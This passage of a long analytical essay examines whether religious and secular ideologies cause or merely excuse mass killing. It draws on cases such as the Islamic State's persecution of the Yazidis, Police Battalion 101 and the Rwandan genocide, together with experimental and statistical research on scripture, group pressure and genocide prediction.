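The Islamic State attacked the Yazidis of Sinjar, in northern Iraq, in August 2014. The Yazidis are a religious minority who believe in one God and revere seven angels. Many of their Muslim neighbours have long identified the chief angel with Satan. Two months after the attack, the Islamic State published a legal defence of what it had done, "The Revival of Slavery Before the Hour", in its English-language magazine *Dabiq*.

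According to the anonymous *Dabiq* article, the group's scholars studied the Yazidis before the attack to decide how to classify them. Under the medieval rules the group claimed to follow, Jews and Christians could keep their religion if they paid a special tax. Muslims who had abandoned Islam had to repent or die, though most jurists forbade enslaving the women among them. The scholars decided that the Yazidis had never been Muslims and were polytheists, so they could not keep their religion by paying the tax, and fighters could enslave the women and children. The article added that Muslims would have to answer on Judgement Day for having let the Yazidis survive so long, and it presented the return of slavery as a sign that the end of the world was near.

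In June 2016 the UN commission of inquiry on Syria found that the Islamic State was committing genocide against the Yazidis. Its fighters had killed men and older boys who refused to convert, sold women and girls as sex slaves, and taken boys to train as soldiers. The commission used the group's own publications as evidence of intent. It also reported that the Islamic State at first let some converted families live together, but decided by the spring of 2015 that the conversions were false and broke the families up. Caesarius had attributed the same fear of false conversion to Arnaud Amalric.

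Most of the Islamic State's victims were Muslims. The group declared Shia Muslims apostates, and in June 2014 its fighters murdered hundreds of Shia cadets, by some counts 1,700, near the Iraqi base of Camp Speicher. That August they killed about 700 members of the Shaitat, a tribe in eastern Syria. The Shaitat were Sunni, like their killers, and their real offence was rebelling against the group. The charge of apostasy turned political enemies into religious ones, so the fighters could kill them in good conscience.

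### A Buddhist sermon to soldiers

On 30 October 2017, Sitagu Sayadaw, one of Myanmar's most respected monks, preached to army officers at a base in Karen State. By then the army had driven more than 600,000 Rohingya out of the country. He told a story from the *Mahavamsa*, a Sri Lankan chronicle about 1,500 years old, in which a Buddhist king is tormented by the number of Tamils his army has killed. Eight enlightened monks comfort him by telling him he has killed only one and a half human beings, one who had fully accepted the Buddha's moral precepts and one who had accepted them only in part. The others, they say, were unbelievers and counted as little more than animals.

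Sitagu Sayadaw added that the Sri Lankan monks, not he, had said this, but that soldiers should keep it in mind. He gave the sermon in another part of the country after the worst of the violence, so it cannot have started the killing. It might have eased the consciences of officers who had taken part or would have to fight again.

Buddhism has no creator god who could order a massacre, and its first precept is to refrain from killing any living being. The monks in the story get around the precept by appealing to another traditional idea, that killing is a graver offence when the victim is more virtuous. If unbelievers have almost no virtue, killing them is barely an offence. Excluding unbelievers from moral protection therefore also happens outside monotheism, although this one sermon doesn't show how common it is among Buddhists.

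### Converts, heaven and the reading of scripture

Religious killers often offer to spare victims who convert. For these killers, killing is a means of ending unbelief. Cathars at Minerve could save their lives by recanting. The Islamic State wrote in a 2016 *Dabiq* article addressed to Western readers that it would always hate unbelievers, but would stop fighting those who converted, submitted and paid the tax, or agreed to a truce. The Nazis did not offer Jews conversion as a way out, because they defined Jews by descent.

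This difference has limits. The Amalekites could not save themselves by converting, and the Manchus, who were said to descend from a fox and a dog, could not change their ancestry. Where conversion was possible, persecutors could always suspect it was insincere. Some secular regimes have also let people change sides, as communist governments did when they sent class enemies for "re-education".

Belief in an afterlife changes how much killers think they can gain. When a government kills for a huge but unlikely benefit in this world, the expected number of lives saved can easily be smaller than the number killed. But if a heretic might send even one other person to hell forever, the expected harm is infinite, however small the probability, and no finite number of deaths could outweigh it. Mistakes also matter less to a believer who thinks God will receive any innocent people killed by accident,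 which is the point of the line attributed to Arnaud. The same reasoning can also stop a believer from killing, since someone who fears eternal punishment for murder has an infinitely strong reason not to risk it.

Believers cannot remove violent passages from a sacred text, so those who object to them have to reinterpret them. In the third century the Christian theologian Origen read the wars of Joshua as an allegory in which the enemy kings stand for the vices in a person's soul. The medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides ruled that Israel had to offer peace even to the seven Canaanite nations, and that these nations no longer existed. In September 2014 more than 120 Muslim scholars argued in an open letter to the leader of the Islamic State that Muslims had agreed to abolish slavery and that Islamic law protected the Yazidis in the same way as Jews and Christians. These readings have shaped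 how huge numbers of people understand their religion. But the violent verses remain in the texts, and anyone can cite them and claim to be returning to their original meaning.

### Cosmic war

In *Terror in the Mind of God* (2000), the American sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer argued that religious militants see an ordinary conflict as part of a "cosmic war" between good and evil. He had interviewed Christians who attacked abortion clinics, leaders of Hamas, members of Aum Shinrikyo and others. He thought people were likely to see a struggle this way when they believed that they were defending their basic identity and dignity, that defeat would be unthinkable, and that they could not win by ordinary means. Such a war is hard to end because the fighters will not compromise with an enemy they see as satanic, and if they are losing, they can tell themselves that victory will come in another generation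 or another world.

The theologian William Cavanaugh objected in *The Myth of Religious Violence* (2009) that "religious violence" is not a separate kind of violence. He accepted that people kill for Christian or Muslim beliefs, but denied that anyone has found a reliable way to separate religion from secular ideology. Most definitions of religion either exclude things that people usually call religions or include nationalism and communism. He noted that Juergensmeyer himself had described secular nationalism as a religion. Cavanaugh argued that scholars call religion dangerous because it is absolutist, divisive and irrational, but that people can be all of these things about their country. He also thought the idea of religious violence was politically useful, because it made Muslim violence look fanatical and the violence of Western states look reasonable.

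The cases mostly support Cavanaugh. The Taiping leaders combined a war on demons with ethnic grievances, and the crusaders gained land as well as forgiveness. Heinrich Himmler and his generals met all three of Juergensmeyer's conditions by 1943 without believing in a war between God and Satan. In *Why religious violence rarely has anything to do with religion*, an article from Utrecht University, the scholar Van Liere attributes many American evangelicals' support in 2026 for the US war against Iran to their belief that Jesus will return soon and that America will have a crucial part in his return. Van Liere describes their reasons as both nationalist and religious, and the two seem hard to separate.

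But Cavanaugh's objection to the category of religion leaves open whether particular beliefs and practices make people more violent. Researchers can test this without agreeing on what religion is. In their studies, reading that God commands violence can make people more willing to support it, while thinking about what God wants often makes them fairer to outsiders.

### Experiments on violent scripture

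In *When God Sanctions Killing* (2007), Bushman, Ridge and colleagues had students read a story from the Book of Judges. A mob rapes a woman, who dies, and her husband calls on the tribes of Israel to take revenge. The researchers told half the students that the story came from the Bible and the other half that it came from an ancient scroll. Half of each group read extra lines, written for the experiment, in which God commands the Israelites to attack.

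The students then played a reaction-speed game in which the winner could blast the loser with noise. The loudest setting was 105 decibels, about as loud as a fire alarm. The researchers measured aggression by how often a student chose one of the two highest settings on a scale from 0 to 10 (Beck, 2009, *Christians and Torture*).

Students at Brigham Young University, a Mormon university in the United States, read a story about an attack. They were more aggressive if they thought the story was biblical, and also if they had read that God commanded the attack. Of the students taking part, 99% believed in God and the Bible. At the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, where 50% believed in God and 27% in the Bible, God's command also increased aggression, most of all among believers. It had a smaller effect on non-believers, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When God Sanctions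 Killing, the People Listen*.

Obedience to God would not easily explain the effect on non-believers. Wright and Khoo (2019), in *Empirical perspectives on religion and violence*, think any authority would have had the same effect, because people are generally more willing to do harm when an authority approves of it. That could be true, but the experiment had no version in which a king or a general gave the order. The experiment is also quite different from a massacre of outsiders, because the war in Judges is between Israelite tribes and the students were blasting someone they took for an ordinary fellow participant.

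Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Bushman's experiment, and related findings have not held up well. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior* reports that 19 laboratories tested 4,674 people and could not reproduce a famous result in which listing the Ten Commandments made people cheat less. FORRT's *Anticipating Divine Protection?*, an entry in a replication catalogue, records two failed attempts to repeat a study in which reminders of God made people take more risks. These experiments differ from Bushman's, but they are a reason for caution about any small study that uses religious reminders.

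A much larger experiment has since tested the effect of scripture more directly. In *Scriptural legitimation and the mobilisation of support for religious violence*, Koopmans, Kanol and Stolle (2020) surveyed about 8,000 Christians, Muslims and Jews in the United States, Germany, Cyprus, Lebanon, Israel, Palestine and Kenya. They asked everyone whether people who "cause mischief and do evil in the eyes of God" should be killed. A randomly chosen half first read that their own scripture says so, with a reference to Deuteronomy or to the fifth chapter of the Quran. The table gives the share who agreed.

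| Respondents | Without the scripture | With the scripture |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18% | 30% |
| Christians | 9% | 12% |
| Jews | 3% | 7% |
| Muslims | 29% | 47% |

The researchers identified fundamentalists by beliefs such as that scripture has only one correct interpretation. Fundamentalists were at least twice as likely as others to agree without seeing the reference, and among Christians and Muslims they also reacted to it more strongly. Once the researchers took fundamentalism into account, how often people prayed and worshipped made little difference. Fundamentalism was more common among the Muslims in the sample (49%) than among the Christians (32%) or the Jews (16%), which explains only part of the gap between the groups. Koopmans and colleagues suggest that the rest arose because Islamist movements and oil-rich states have spread literal readings of the Quran for decades. They think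 this is more likely than a cause in Islam itself, since the Bible also has plenty of violent passages, but they admit that the experiment cannot rule out such a cause.

Some respondents may have agreed because they did not want to contradict their holy book, rather than because they wanted anyone dead. The researchers reply that all believers want to look like good believers, so this motive could not explain why fundamentalists reacted most. This reply is weak, because disagreeing with a verse is much more uncomfortable for someone who thinks every verse is literally true. The summary of scripture used in the experiment was also harsher than the original texts. The verse in the Quran lists exile as one of several possible punishments, and the next verse exempts people who repent before they are caught. However, recruiters also quote selectively, so the experiment was realistic in that respect.

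Koopmans and colleagues also mention a collection of 2,000 extremist Muslim texts and say that about three quarters of them cite passages that condone or prescribe violence. But Halverson, Furlow and Corman, who analysed that collection in 2012, found that the quotations were mainly about being victims, suffering dishonour and taking revenge, rather than conquering unbelievers. If so, extremists use scripture largely to support a claim of self-defence, which Himmler and the editors of *Kangura* also made, without citing scripture.

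### Going to services and thinking about God

Attending religious services may be more closely linked to support for violence than private devotion is. Ginges, Hansen and Norenzayan (2009), in *Religion and Support for Suicide Attacks*, found in two surveys of Palestinian Muslims that people who went to the mosque more often were more likely to support suicide attacks, but how often they prayed made no difference. In a survey of six religious groups in six countries, people who regularly attended services were more likely to combine a willingness to die for their religion with hostility to other religions, while people who prayed regularly were not.

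The researchers also ran an experiment with Israeli settlers. They asked one group how often they went to synagogue, another how often they prayed to God, and a third neither question. They then asked all three about Baruch Goldstein, who shot 29 Muslims dead in a mosque in Hebron in 1994. In the synagogue group, 23% called his attack "extremely heroic", compared with 6% in the prayer group and 15% in the third group. The researchers concluded that worshipping together strengthens commitment to the group, and that this commitment, more than devotion to God, makes people willing to support attacks on outsiders.

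If they are right, a political movement with frequent rallies might have the same effect, as Wright and Khoo argue. But only the experiment with settlers tested cause and effect, and it was small. In the surveys, people who already supported attacks may have gone to the mosque more often, or mosque-goers may have heard preachers who praised the attackers. By contrast, Wright and Khoo cite an Indonesian study in which more observant Muslims were less likely to agree with violent jihad.

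Ginges, Sheikh and colleagues (2016), in *Thinking from God's perspective decreases biased valuation of the life of a nonbeliever*, asked 555 Palestinians aged 12 to 18 whether a Palestinian man should die to save five children from a runaway truck. They asked once about Palestinian children and once about Jewish Israeli children, and then asked what Allah would want. On average, the participants thought God was less biased than they were. When they answered for themselves, 42% valued the Palestinian children more and 55% treated the two groups equally. When they answered for Allah, those figures were 30% and 66%.

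*Does seeing things from God's point of view make you less biased?* (2016), a critical blog post, points out that the bias was still large even from Allah's perspective, with about ten times as many participants favouring the Palestinian children as the Israeli ones. The researchers also asked whether Muslims had a duty to kill unbelievers, but they reported only that the more biased participants were more likely to say yes, not how many did. They did not ask about anyone else's point of view, so participants might have been just as fair if they had imagined the opinion of a judge or a grandmother.

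The basic result seems to hold elsewhere. Pasek et al. (2020) found it among 384 Jewish Israelis and 539 Christian and Hindu Fijians, who believed that God would approve more strongly than they did of someone from their own group dying to save outsiders. Smith, Pasek and colleagues, in *Thinking About God Discourages Dehumanization of Religious Outgroups*, extended the research to dehumanisation in seven studies with 2,323 people, nearly all American Christians or Israeli Jews. However, *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric* (2009) found that people's own opinions match what they think God believes more closely than what they think other people believe. Someone who already wants a group dead may therefore have little trouble believing that God agrees.

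Most of these answers had no consequences for the participants, so Pasek, Vishkin and colleagues (2025) used real money in *In Their God We Trust*. They recruited 1,784 Christians and Muslims in the United States, Jews and Muslims in Israel, and Christians and Hindus in Fiji. In the American version, one player received $5 and could send any part of it to a second player. The researchers tripled whatever the first player sent, and the second player decided how much to return. In some rounds, the researchers asked the second player to think about how God would want them to behave, and told the first player about this request.

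American players normally returned 47% of the money, and thinking about God raised this by 13 percentage points, whether or not their partner shared their religion. First players also sent more to someone who they knew would be thinking about God, even if it was the God of another religion. The effects were smaller in Fiji. In Israel, where the study took place soon after deadly clashes between Jews and Arabs in May 2021, thinking about God did not change how much Jewish players returned to Muslims.

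Players in the game could be generous or selfish but could not attack anyone, and Pasek and colleagues say the game cannot show whether belief in God reduces conflict. Asking people what God would want from them may also bring out the kindest version of their religion. A preacher who wants a war would probably ask a different question, and might tell people the answer. Carnegie Mellon University quotes Argo, one of the researchers on the 2016 study, as similarly cautioning that other parts of religion, such as collective rituals, might still lead to aggression.

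### The record of religious violence

Feldman and Ruffle (2008) compared terrorist groups in a database of domestic terrorism and found that religious groups carried out fewer attacks on average than nationalist, communist and other groups, but that their attacks claimed at least as many victims with almost every tactic, including suicide bombing. This could be because religion makes people willing to kill more indiscriminately, or because members of religious groups trust one another and so are better at organising difficult attacks. Feldman and Ruffle started from theories of the second kind, which emphasise how well a group works rather than what its scripture says. Filote, in *Suicide Attacks and Religious Cleavages*, tested whether suicide attacks are more common where the two sides have different religions, and found no sign that this was an important condition.

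Violence also influences religion. Pasek and colleagues cite research in which war made people take part in religion more and believe in a more punishing God. Part of any link between religious fervour and killing may therefore come from wars that began for other reasons and then made people more religious.

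## Does ideology cause mass killing, or only excuse it?

Leaders who have already decided to kill can use whatever doctrine is available to defend the decision, so a doctrine that accompanies a massacre may have done little to cause it. Nobody can observe what the same people would have done in the same situation with different beliefs, so scholars rely on indirect evidence: a police battalion whose men could refuse to shoot, statistics on countries in crisis, interviews with convicted killers, and a radio station that only some Rwandan villages could receive.

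### The men who could have refused

On 13 July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp told the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 that they had orders to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a small town in occupied Poland. He was visibly upset and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of the nearly 500 men stepped forward. The others killed about 1,500 people that day. By November 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and forced another 45,000 onto trains to the Treblinka death camp.

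The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed these events in *Ordinary Men* (1992), mostly from interrogations that West German prosecutors conducted in the 1960s. Most of the men were middle-aged reservists from Hamburg who had grown up before the Nazis came to power. Browning estimated that 10% to 20% of those assigned to the firing squads avoided shooting or stopped after they had started. He attributed the behaviour of the rest mainly to conformity and deference to authority. A man who stepped out left his share of a horrible job to his comrades and risked looking like a coward. Browning thought that years of antisemitic propaganda had made the killing easier but had not been enough to turn these men into killers.

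Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that the men killed because they thought it was right, and that most ordinary Germans shared an "eliminationist" antisemitism. According to Leader Maynard, Goldhagen considered this belief a necessary and sufficient motive for the Holocaust. The best evidence for his view is what the men did without orders. Some humiliated their victims before shooting them, took photographs as souvenirs, or volunteered for patrols that hunted Jews hiding in the forests. Fear of looking weak doesn't explain this well. It is also hard to see why so many men would turn down Trapp's offer if they thought the killing was simply murder.

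But Goldhagen discounted the men's claims of reluctance unless other evidence supported them, because they had legal reasons to lie. This is sensible for a single witness, but it removes most of the evidence that could have counted against his theory. Browning also pointed out that the battalion included a few men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up in Germany, and that nothing in the testimony suggests they behaved differently. Ukrainian, Latvian and Lithuanian auxiliaries did much of the shooting elsewhere in eastern Europe, so a belief peculiar to Germans cannot have been necessary for taking part.

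Browning seems to have the better explanation of why men with no strong wish to kill went along, but he leaves open why anyone gave the order. Followers can obey or conform only if there is already someone giving orders and a group going along with them, and at some point a person with real choices has to decide that killing civilians is the right policy.

### Killing as a way to win

In *Final Solutions* (2004), the political scientist Ben Valentino argued that a small group can organise a mass killing without much public enthusiasm, and that leaders do so when they think it will solve a serious problem. The problem is often a guerrilla war. Guerrillas are hard to find and depend on villagers for food, shelter and information, so a government that cannot catch the fighters may attack the villagers instead. Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay tested this in *Draining the Sea* (2004), using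 147 wars between 1945 and 2000. They found that mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Among guerrilla wars, it was much more likely where the rebels had strong local support or posed a major military threat.

Alexander Downes extended the argument to wars between states in *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008). He found that governments attack civilians when they are desperate to avoid defeat, or when they want to annex land where an enemy population lives. In *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves*, Downes argues that indiscriminate violence has sometimes defeated an insurgency, though it is commonly thought to backfire. In his example, the Boer War of 1899 to 1902 in southern Africa, British troops burned the Boers' farms and moved their families into camps, where well over 20,000 people, most of them children, died of disease and hunger. The remaining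 guerrillas surrendered. Britain had no doctrine that called for exterminating the Boers, and after the war it tried to make them loyal subjects.

The behaviour of the opposition matters in peacetime crises too. In *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings*, Perkoski and Chenoweth (2018) studied uprisings that aimed to overthrow a government or break away from it. Governments deliberately killed at least 1,000 civilians in just under half of them, but far less often when the opposition was nonviolent. If leaders killed only because of what they believed about their opponents, the opponents' methods should have made less difference.

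The strategic explanation has two weaknesses. First, most governments at war don't resort to mass killing. Leader Maynard cites an estimate that states have targeted civilians in between a fifth and a third of all wars, so many leaders in dangerous situations have chosen other options. Second, mass killing often harms the people who order it. In Guatemala, the army's massacres of Maya villagers drove many Maya to join the guerrillas. Stalin's purge of the Red Army, part of the Great Terror, left it severely weakened when Germany invaded.

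Defenders of the strategic view can rightly reply that a rational policy may still fail and that leaders in a war act on poor information. But bad information alone should lead leaders to underestimate threats as well as overestimate them, and these leaders tended to greatly overestimate how dangerous unarmed people were. Valentino himself thinks that some leaders kill to carry out a radical communist or racist programme, so his position is less opposed to ideological explanations than it seems.

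### Ideology without true believers

Leader Maynard accepts most of what Browning and Valentino say but denies that it makes ideology unimportant. He argues that ideology gives both strategic thinking and social pressure their direction. A general needs some idea of who the enemy is before he can choose a strategy. Comrades can pressure each other to do almost anything, including run into burning buildings, so pressure does not explain why the men of Battalion 101 shot Jews. On his account, they did so because they belonged to an institution that treated Jews as enemies.

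Leader Maynard thinks both sides of the older debate assumed that ideology works only through "true believers", people deeply committed to a vision of society. Goldhagen's side claimed to find many. The sceptics found few and concluded that ideology hardly mattered. Leader Maynard argues that most perpetrators fall somewhere in between. Many have only recently accepted the reasons for killing, and accept them half-heartedly or as common knowledge. Others don't believe the reasons at all but act as if they did, because their superiors and colleagues expect it. A careerist who denounces imaginary traitors may care only about promotion, but he can win promotion this way only in a state whose ideology rewards it.

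In Leader Maynard's theory, an ideology can work through people who believe it, half believe it or privately reject it. This explains why interviews with killers can turn up so few fanatics, but it also makes the theory hard to test, because almost no fact about the perpetrators could count against it. His definition of ideology adds to the problem because it covers any distinctive political worldview, and every leader has one. All four of the campaigns he studies in detail ended in mass killing, so they can't be compared with one that didn't.

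Part of the theory can still be tested. Leader Maynard predicts that mass killing becomes a serious possibility when hardliners dominate the government during a crisis, and that other factions in the same crisis would almost always choose something less extreme. Testing this requires a measure of leaders' ideology from before any killing began, for crises that ended in mass killing and those that did not.

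### What predicts genocide

The political scientist Barbara Harff made the best-known attempt to answer this question, in a study that the CIA commissioned in 1998. *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff 2003) compared 126 cases of internal war or regime collapse that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 of which led to genocide or to politicide, the mass killing of political opponents. Harff recorded whether the ruling elite held an exclusionary ideology, a belief system whose overriding purpose or principle justifies restricting, persecuting or eliminating certain categories of people. She then used logistic regression to estimate how much each condition raised the odds of genocide or politicide when the others stayed the same.

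Six conditions made genocide or politicide more likely: more political upheaval in the previous 15 years, an earlier genocide, an exclusionary ideology, autocracy, a ruling elite from an ethnic minority, and little foreign trade. Ethnic diversity itself made no difference. The model correctly classified 26 of the 35 genocides and politicides and 66 of the 91 other crises.

An exclusionary ideology multiplied the odds of genocide or politicide by 2.55, but genocide is rare even in countries in crisis. In the model, a country in crisis with none of the six conditions has a 2.8% chance of genocide or politicide, and an exclusionary ideology alone raises this to 6.9%. A country with the other five conditions but no exclusionary ideology already has a 79% chance, and adding the ideology raises it to 90%. According to this model, ideology is one substantial risk among several and is not necessary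 for genocide or politicide.

Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, found that Harff had timed her measurements inconsistently. For crises that led to genocide, she had measured conditions in the year before the killing, which might be years into the crisis. For the others, she had used the time around the start of the crisis. Hazlett measured every country in the year before its crisis and reran the model on 124 crises. The table gives the results for the four yes-or-no conditions. The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong by chance if no link existed.

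| Condition | Odds multiplied by, Harff | Odds multiplied by, Hazlett |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 3.40 (p = 0.03) | 4.57 (p = 0.009) |
| Earlier genocide | 3.39 (p = 0.09) | 1.77 (p = 0.47) |
| Exclusionary ideology | 2.55 (p = 0.07) | 3.67 (p = 0.02) |
| Elite from an ethnic minority | 2.56 (p = 0.09) | 1.63 (p = 0.41) |

Two of the conditions lost most of their predictive power, while ideology became a stronger predictor. This is some of the best evidence that ideology is more than an excuse, because an excuse that leaders invent during or after a massacre could not have predicted it before the crisis started.

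Hazlett then built a model around the strategic view, adding whether the crisis began with a war, how strong the state was (measured by its iron and steel production) and how large its army was. The estimated effect of ideology grew, to about 18 times the odds in one version and 55 times in another. These numbers are too large to be believable as a real effect. The data contain only 33 genocides and politicides, and the final version has nine predictors, so it could easily be fitting chance patterns. Hazlett also says his aim was to forecast genocide, not to prove what causes it. Still, if ideology were only a cover for strategic motives, its estimated effect should have shrunk when the strategic factors were added.

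A larger problem is how Harff decided which ideologies were exclusionary. Her list includes strict Marxist-Leninist states, states under Islamic law, rigidly anti-communist regimes, governments that proclaim the superiority of one ethnic group, and strictly secular ones that shut religious movements out of politics. East Germany, Saudi Arabia, South Korea before the late 1980s, Turkey and Bhutan all count. A category this broad measures a regime's official doctrine, which is little evidence of whether its leaders think some group must disappear. Harff did the coding herself and a second team repeated it, but anyone who knows which countries had genocides may be quicker to see their ideologies as exclusionary. Also, 25 of the 37 episodes on her full list are politicides only, so the results apply more to the killing of opponents than to attempts to destroy a people.

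More recent studies have widened the range of cases without settling the question. In *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (2018), Nam Kyu Kim found that leaders who had come to power through a revolution were more likely than others to begin a genocide or politicide between 1955 and 2004. This could be because of their beliefs, but revolutionaries also tend to have disciplined, loyal organisations that are capable of killing on a large scale. In 2020, a team led by Charles Butcher published a dataset of targeted mass killings from 1946 to 2017. *Civilized Barbarism*, an article in the journal *International Organization*, adds 193 colonial wars fought between 1816 and 2003, most of which fall outside the period that Harff and Valentino studied. It suggests that the presence of settlers can harden racial attitudes while also starting a violent competition for land and labour. If so, the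 ideology and the material motive grow together, and it may be impossible to tell which one caused the killing.

### Hate radio and the Rwandan killers

Rwanda offers much more detailed evidence about the people who carried out a genocide. In 2002 Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators in prisons around the country. He chose men who had confessed and already been sentenced, because they had less to gain by lying. In *The Order of Genocide* (2006), he reported that nearly two thirds gave pressure from other Hutu as their main reason for taking part. Others spoke of fear and anger after the president was assassinated on 6 April 1994 and full-scale war with the RPF resumed. Few said they had hated Tutsi beforehand, and many had Tutsi relatives.

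These answers are convenient for the men who gave them, since being pressured into killing sounds better than wanting to. But other evidence also points to social pressure. Omar McDoom collected data on 3,426 residents of one Rwandan community and found in 2013 that people were more likely to take part if they lived near other perpetrators or shared a household with one. Private opinions of Tutsi would not obviously follow this pattern, although neighbours and relatives do tend to think alike.

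The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott used Rwanda's many hills to test the effect of propaganda on the killing. RTLM, the radio station that called for the extermination of the Tutsi, had two transmitters. An FM signal travels roughly in a straight line, so a hill between the transmitter and a village can block it. Two villages could be equally far from the transmitter, at a similar altitude and equally poor, yet only one of them could hear the station. As long as the hills in between had no other influence on the killing, chance in effect decided which villages received RTLM, which makes this a natural experiment.

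In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), Yanagizawa-Drott compared predicted reception of the Rwandan radio station RTLM in about 1,000 villages with how many people local courts later prosecuted for violence. Villages with better reception had more perpetrators. He estimated that the station was responsible for about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total, and for nearly a third of the participation in militias and other organised groups. Much of the effect on militias came from villages whose neighbours could hear the station, which suggests that listeners recruited people who had not listened.

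Gordon Danning argued in 2018 that being able to receive a station is a poor measure of listening to it, and that what we know about the broadcasts and their audience makes such a large effect hard to believe. In a later article, Leader Maynard accused Danning of citing the research on speech and violence very selectively. The court records may also include many false or exaggerated accusations, since they contain around 500,000 accused, while Straus put the number of attackers at between 175,000 and 210,000. If people in villages with good reception were also quicker to accuse one another, the estimated effect of the broadcasts would be too high.

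Even if the estimate is right, it may not measure the effect of belief. RTLM told listeners that Tutsi were the enemy, but it also told them where Tutsi were hiding and made it clear that the authorities wanted Tutsi dead. Listeners could act on this information without changing their beliefs. Thorsten Rogall's *Mobilizing the Masses for Genocide* (2021) shows how much organisation alone could increase participation. Heavy rain made some villages harder for militias to reach by road, and Rogall used this to estimate that each militiaman who arrived from outside led to about seven more civilian perpetrators.

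The interviews and the radio study produced fairly similar results, though they are often set against each other. About 15% of the prisoners Straus interviewed said that radio had led them to take part. Yanagizawa-Drott's figure of 10% measures something slightly different, but both figures imply that most killers would have taken part without RTLM and that the station added tens of thousands of killers. Neither study shows what would have happened if the leaders in Kigali had not believed, or had not found it useful to claim, that every Tutsi was an accomplice of the RPF.

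### Counting the victims of fanaticism

David Althaus and his co-authors take a much broader approach in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which appeared between late October 2025 and late February 2026. They define fanatics as people who are absolutely certain about both facts and morals, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and are willing to use any means, including brutal violence. All three traits come in degrees, and the most dangerous fanatics score highly on each.

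Althaus and his co-authors judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. They attribute the other two, the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo, mainly to great-power rivalry and greed. Of the 253 million deaths in events that each killed more than 500,000 people, they attribute 174 million (69%) to fanatical actors and 40 million (16%) to actors who were not fanatical. The remaining deaths, about 39 million, are in neither group.

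They count only deaths from intentional violence, because they want to know what people with power would do on purpose. They therefore include the famine in Ukraine in the early 1930s, because they judge that Stalin deliberately made it worse. They exclude about 30 million deaths in Mao's Great Leap Forward and between 25 and 30 million in the famines of British India. The rule is hard to apply consistently, and for some nineteenth-century events, including the Taiping Rebellion, they also count deaths from hunger and disease. Adding the excluded famine deaths to the total would lower the fanatical share only to about 56%, or to about 66% if Mao's famine counted as the work of fanatics.

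Classifying the perpetrators is a much bigger problem. Althaus and his co-authors write that they "aren't historians" and are unsure about many of their decisions. For the ten worst cases, "major driver" means that in their opinion fanaticism was among the handful of most important causes, so other causes may have been just as important. The definition of fanaticism is also partly circular. If willingness to use extreme violence helps make someone a fanatic, people who commit enormous atrocities will usually qualify.

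The label can also be applied very broadly. In an online discussion of the essay, an Indonesian sociologist brought up the massacres of 1965 and 1966, in which Suharto's army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people with encouragement from Western governments. The sociologist saw them as a warning about ideologies whose followers consider them rational and liberal. One of the essay's authors replied that "fanatical anti-communism", especially on the American side, had been largely responsible. That may be right, but if the planners of American foreign policy in the 1960s count as fanatics, the label no longer identifies an unusual kind of regime.

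Another commenter objected that the Mongol conquests and European colonialism needed very little ideology, and compared ideology to a small rider on an elephant that would have trampled just as many people without him. The reply was that Genghis Khan may have thought Heaven had chosen him to rule the world, and that without fanaticism the Holocaust, the Great Purge and the Cultural Revolution would plausibly not have happened. This is convincing about those three, but much less so about the Mongols, who tolerated most religions. The essay also leaves out most victims of the Atlantic slave trade because they died before 1800. Including them would add at least one more enormous atrocity motivated mainly by profit.

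The count shows that regimes with extreme ideologies have been present at most of the worst violence of the past two centuries. The 69% does not measure the share of deaths that would have been avoided without fanaticism, and nobody has a good estimate of that share.

### Who, when and how many

Ideology most clearly affects who is killed. In September 1942, after someone killed a German sergeant near the Polish village of Talcyn, Major Trapp was ordered to shoot 200 people in reprisal. His battalion shot 78 Poles, whom he chose in consultation with the local mayor. To fill the quota, he then had his men shoot about 180 Jews from a nearby ghetto, who had nothing to do with the sergeant's death. The same men shot both groups, under the same commander and the same pressure, but Jewish lives counted for less than Polish lives in the institution they served. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge singled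 out the Cham, a Muslim minority who, as Harff notes, posed no obvious threat to them. Strategy alone does not easily explain the choice of such victims.

Crises mostly determine when mass killing happens. All but one of the 37 episodes on Harff's list began during or just after an internal war or the collapse of a regime, and she reclassified the exception, in Syria, as a small revolutionary war. Hostile ideas can exist for decades without leading to mass killing. According to *‘The Symptoms of an Explosive Situation’*, a United Nations commissioner warned in 1962 that tension in Rwanda might end in the gradual extermination of most of the Tutsi. Killings in 1963 and 1964 took between 12,000 and 20,000 lives, but the genocide came thirty years later, after a rebel invasion and an assassination. Hazlett also found that the conditions that help predict whether a crisis will lead to genocide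 differ from those that help predict the year. But ideology can influence the timing indirectly, because some leaders, such as Hitler, start the wars in which they then kill civilians.

The evidence is weakest on how ideology affects the number of deaths. Harff and Hazlett estimated whether a genocide would happen, not how many people it would kill. Harff's list has four episodes with at least a million deaths: Cambodia, Sudan from 1983, Afghanistan from 1978 and Pakistan in 1971. Of these, she uses only Cambodia as a model of ideological killing. The other three took place in wars against rebels or separatists, although the governments of Sudan and Afghanistan also had strong ideological programmes. Cambodia had by far the smallest population of the four, and the Khmer Rouge killed or starved roughly a quarter of it.

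This suggests that ideology can greatly increase the share of a population that a regime is willing to kill, but the number killed also depends on the size of the country, the reach of the state and how long the killers stay in power. The Khmer Rouge lost power when Vietnam invaded in 1979, and the RPF's victory in July 1994 ended the genocide in Rwanda. In both countries the killing stopped because the killers lost a war, and there is little sign that they would have stopped on their own.

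## What in group psychology makes killing outsiders acceptable?

People readily favour members of their own group, even if the group is only a few minutes old and means nothing to them. But in experiments, most people avoid hurting outsiders when they can help their own group some other way. Psychologists disagree about how killers get past this reluctance. The traditional view is that they stop seeing their victims as human, while critics argue that many killers see their victims as human beings who deserve to die.

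### How little it takes to form a group

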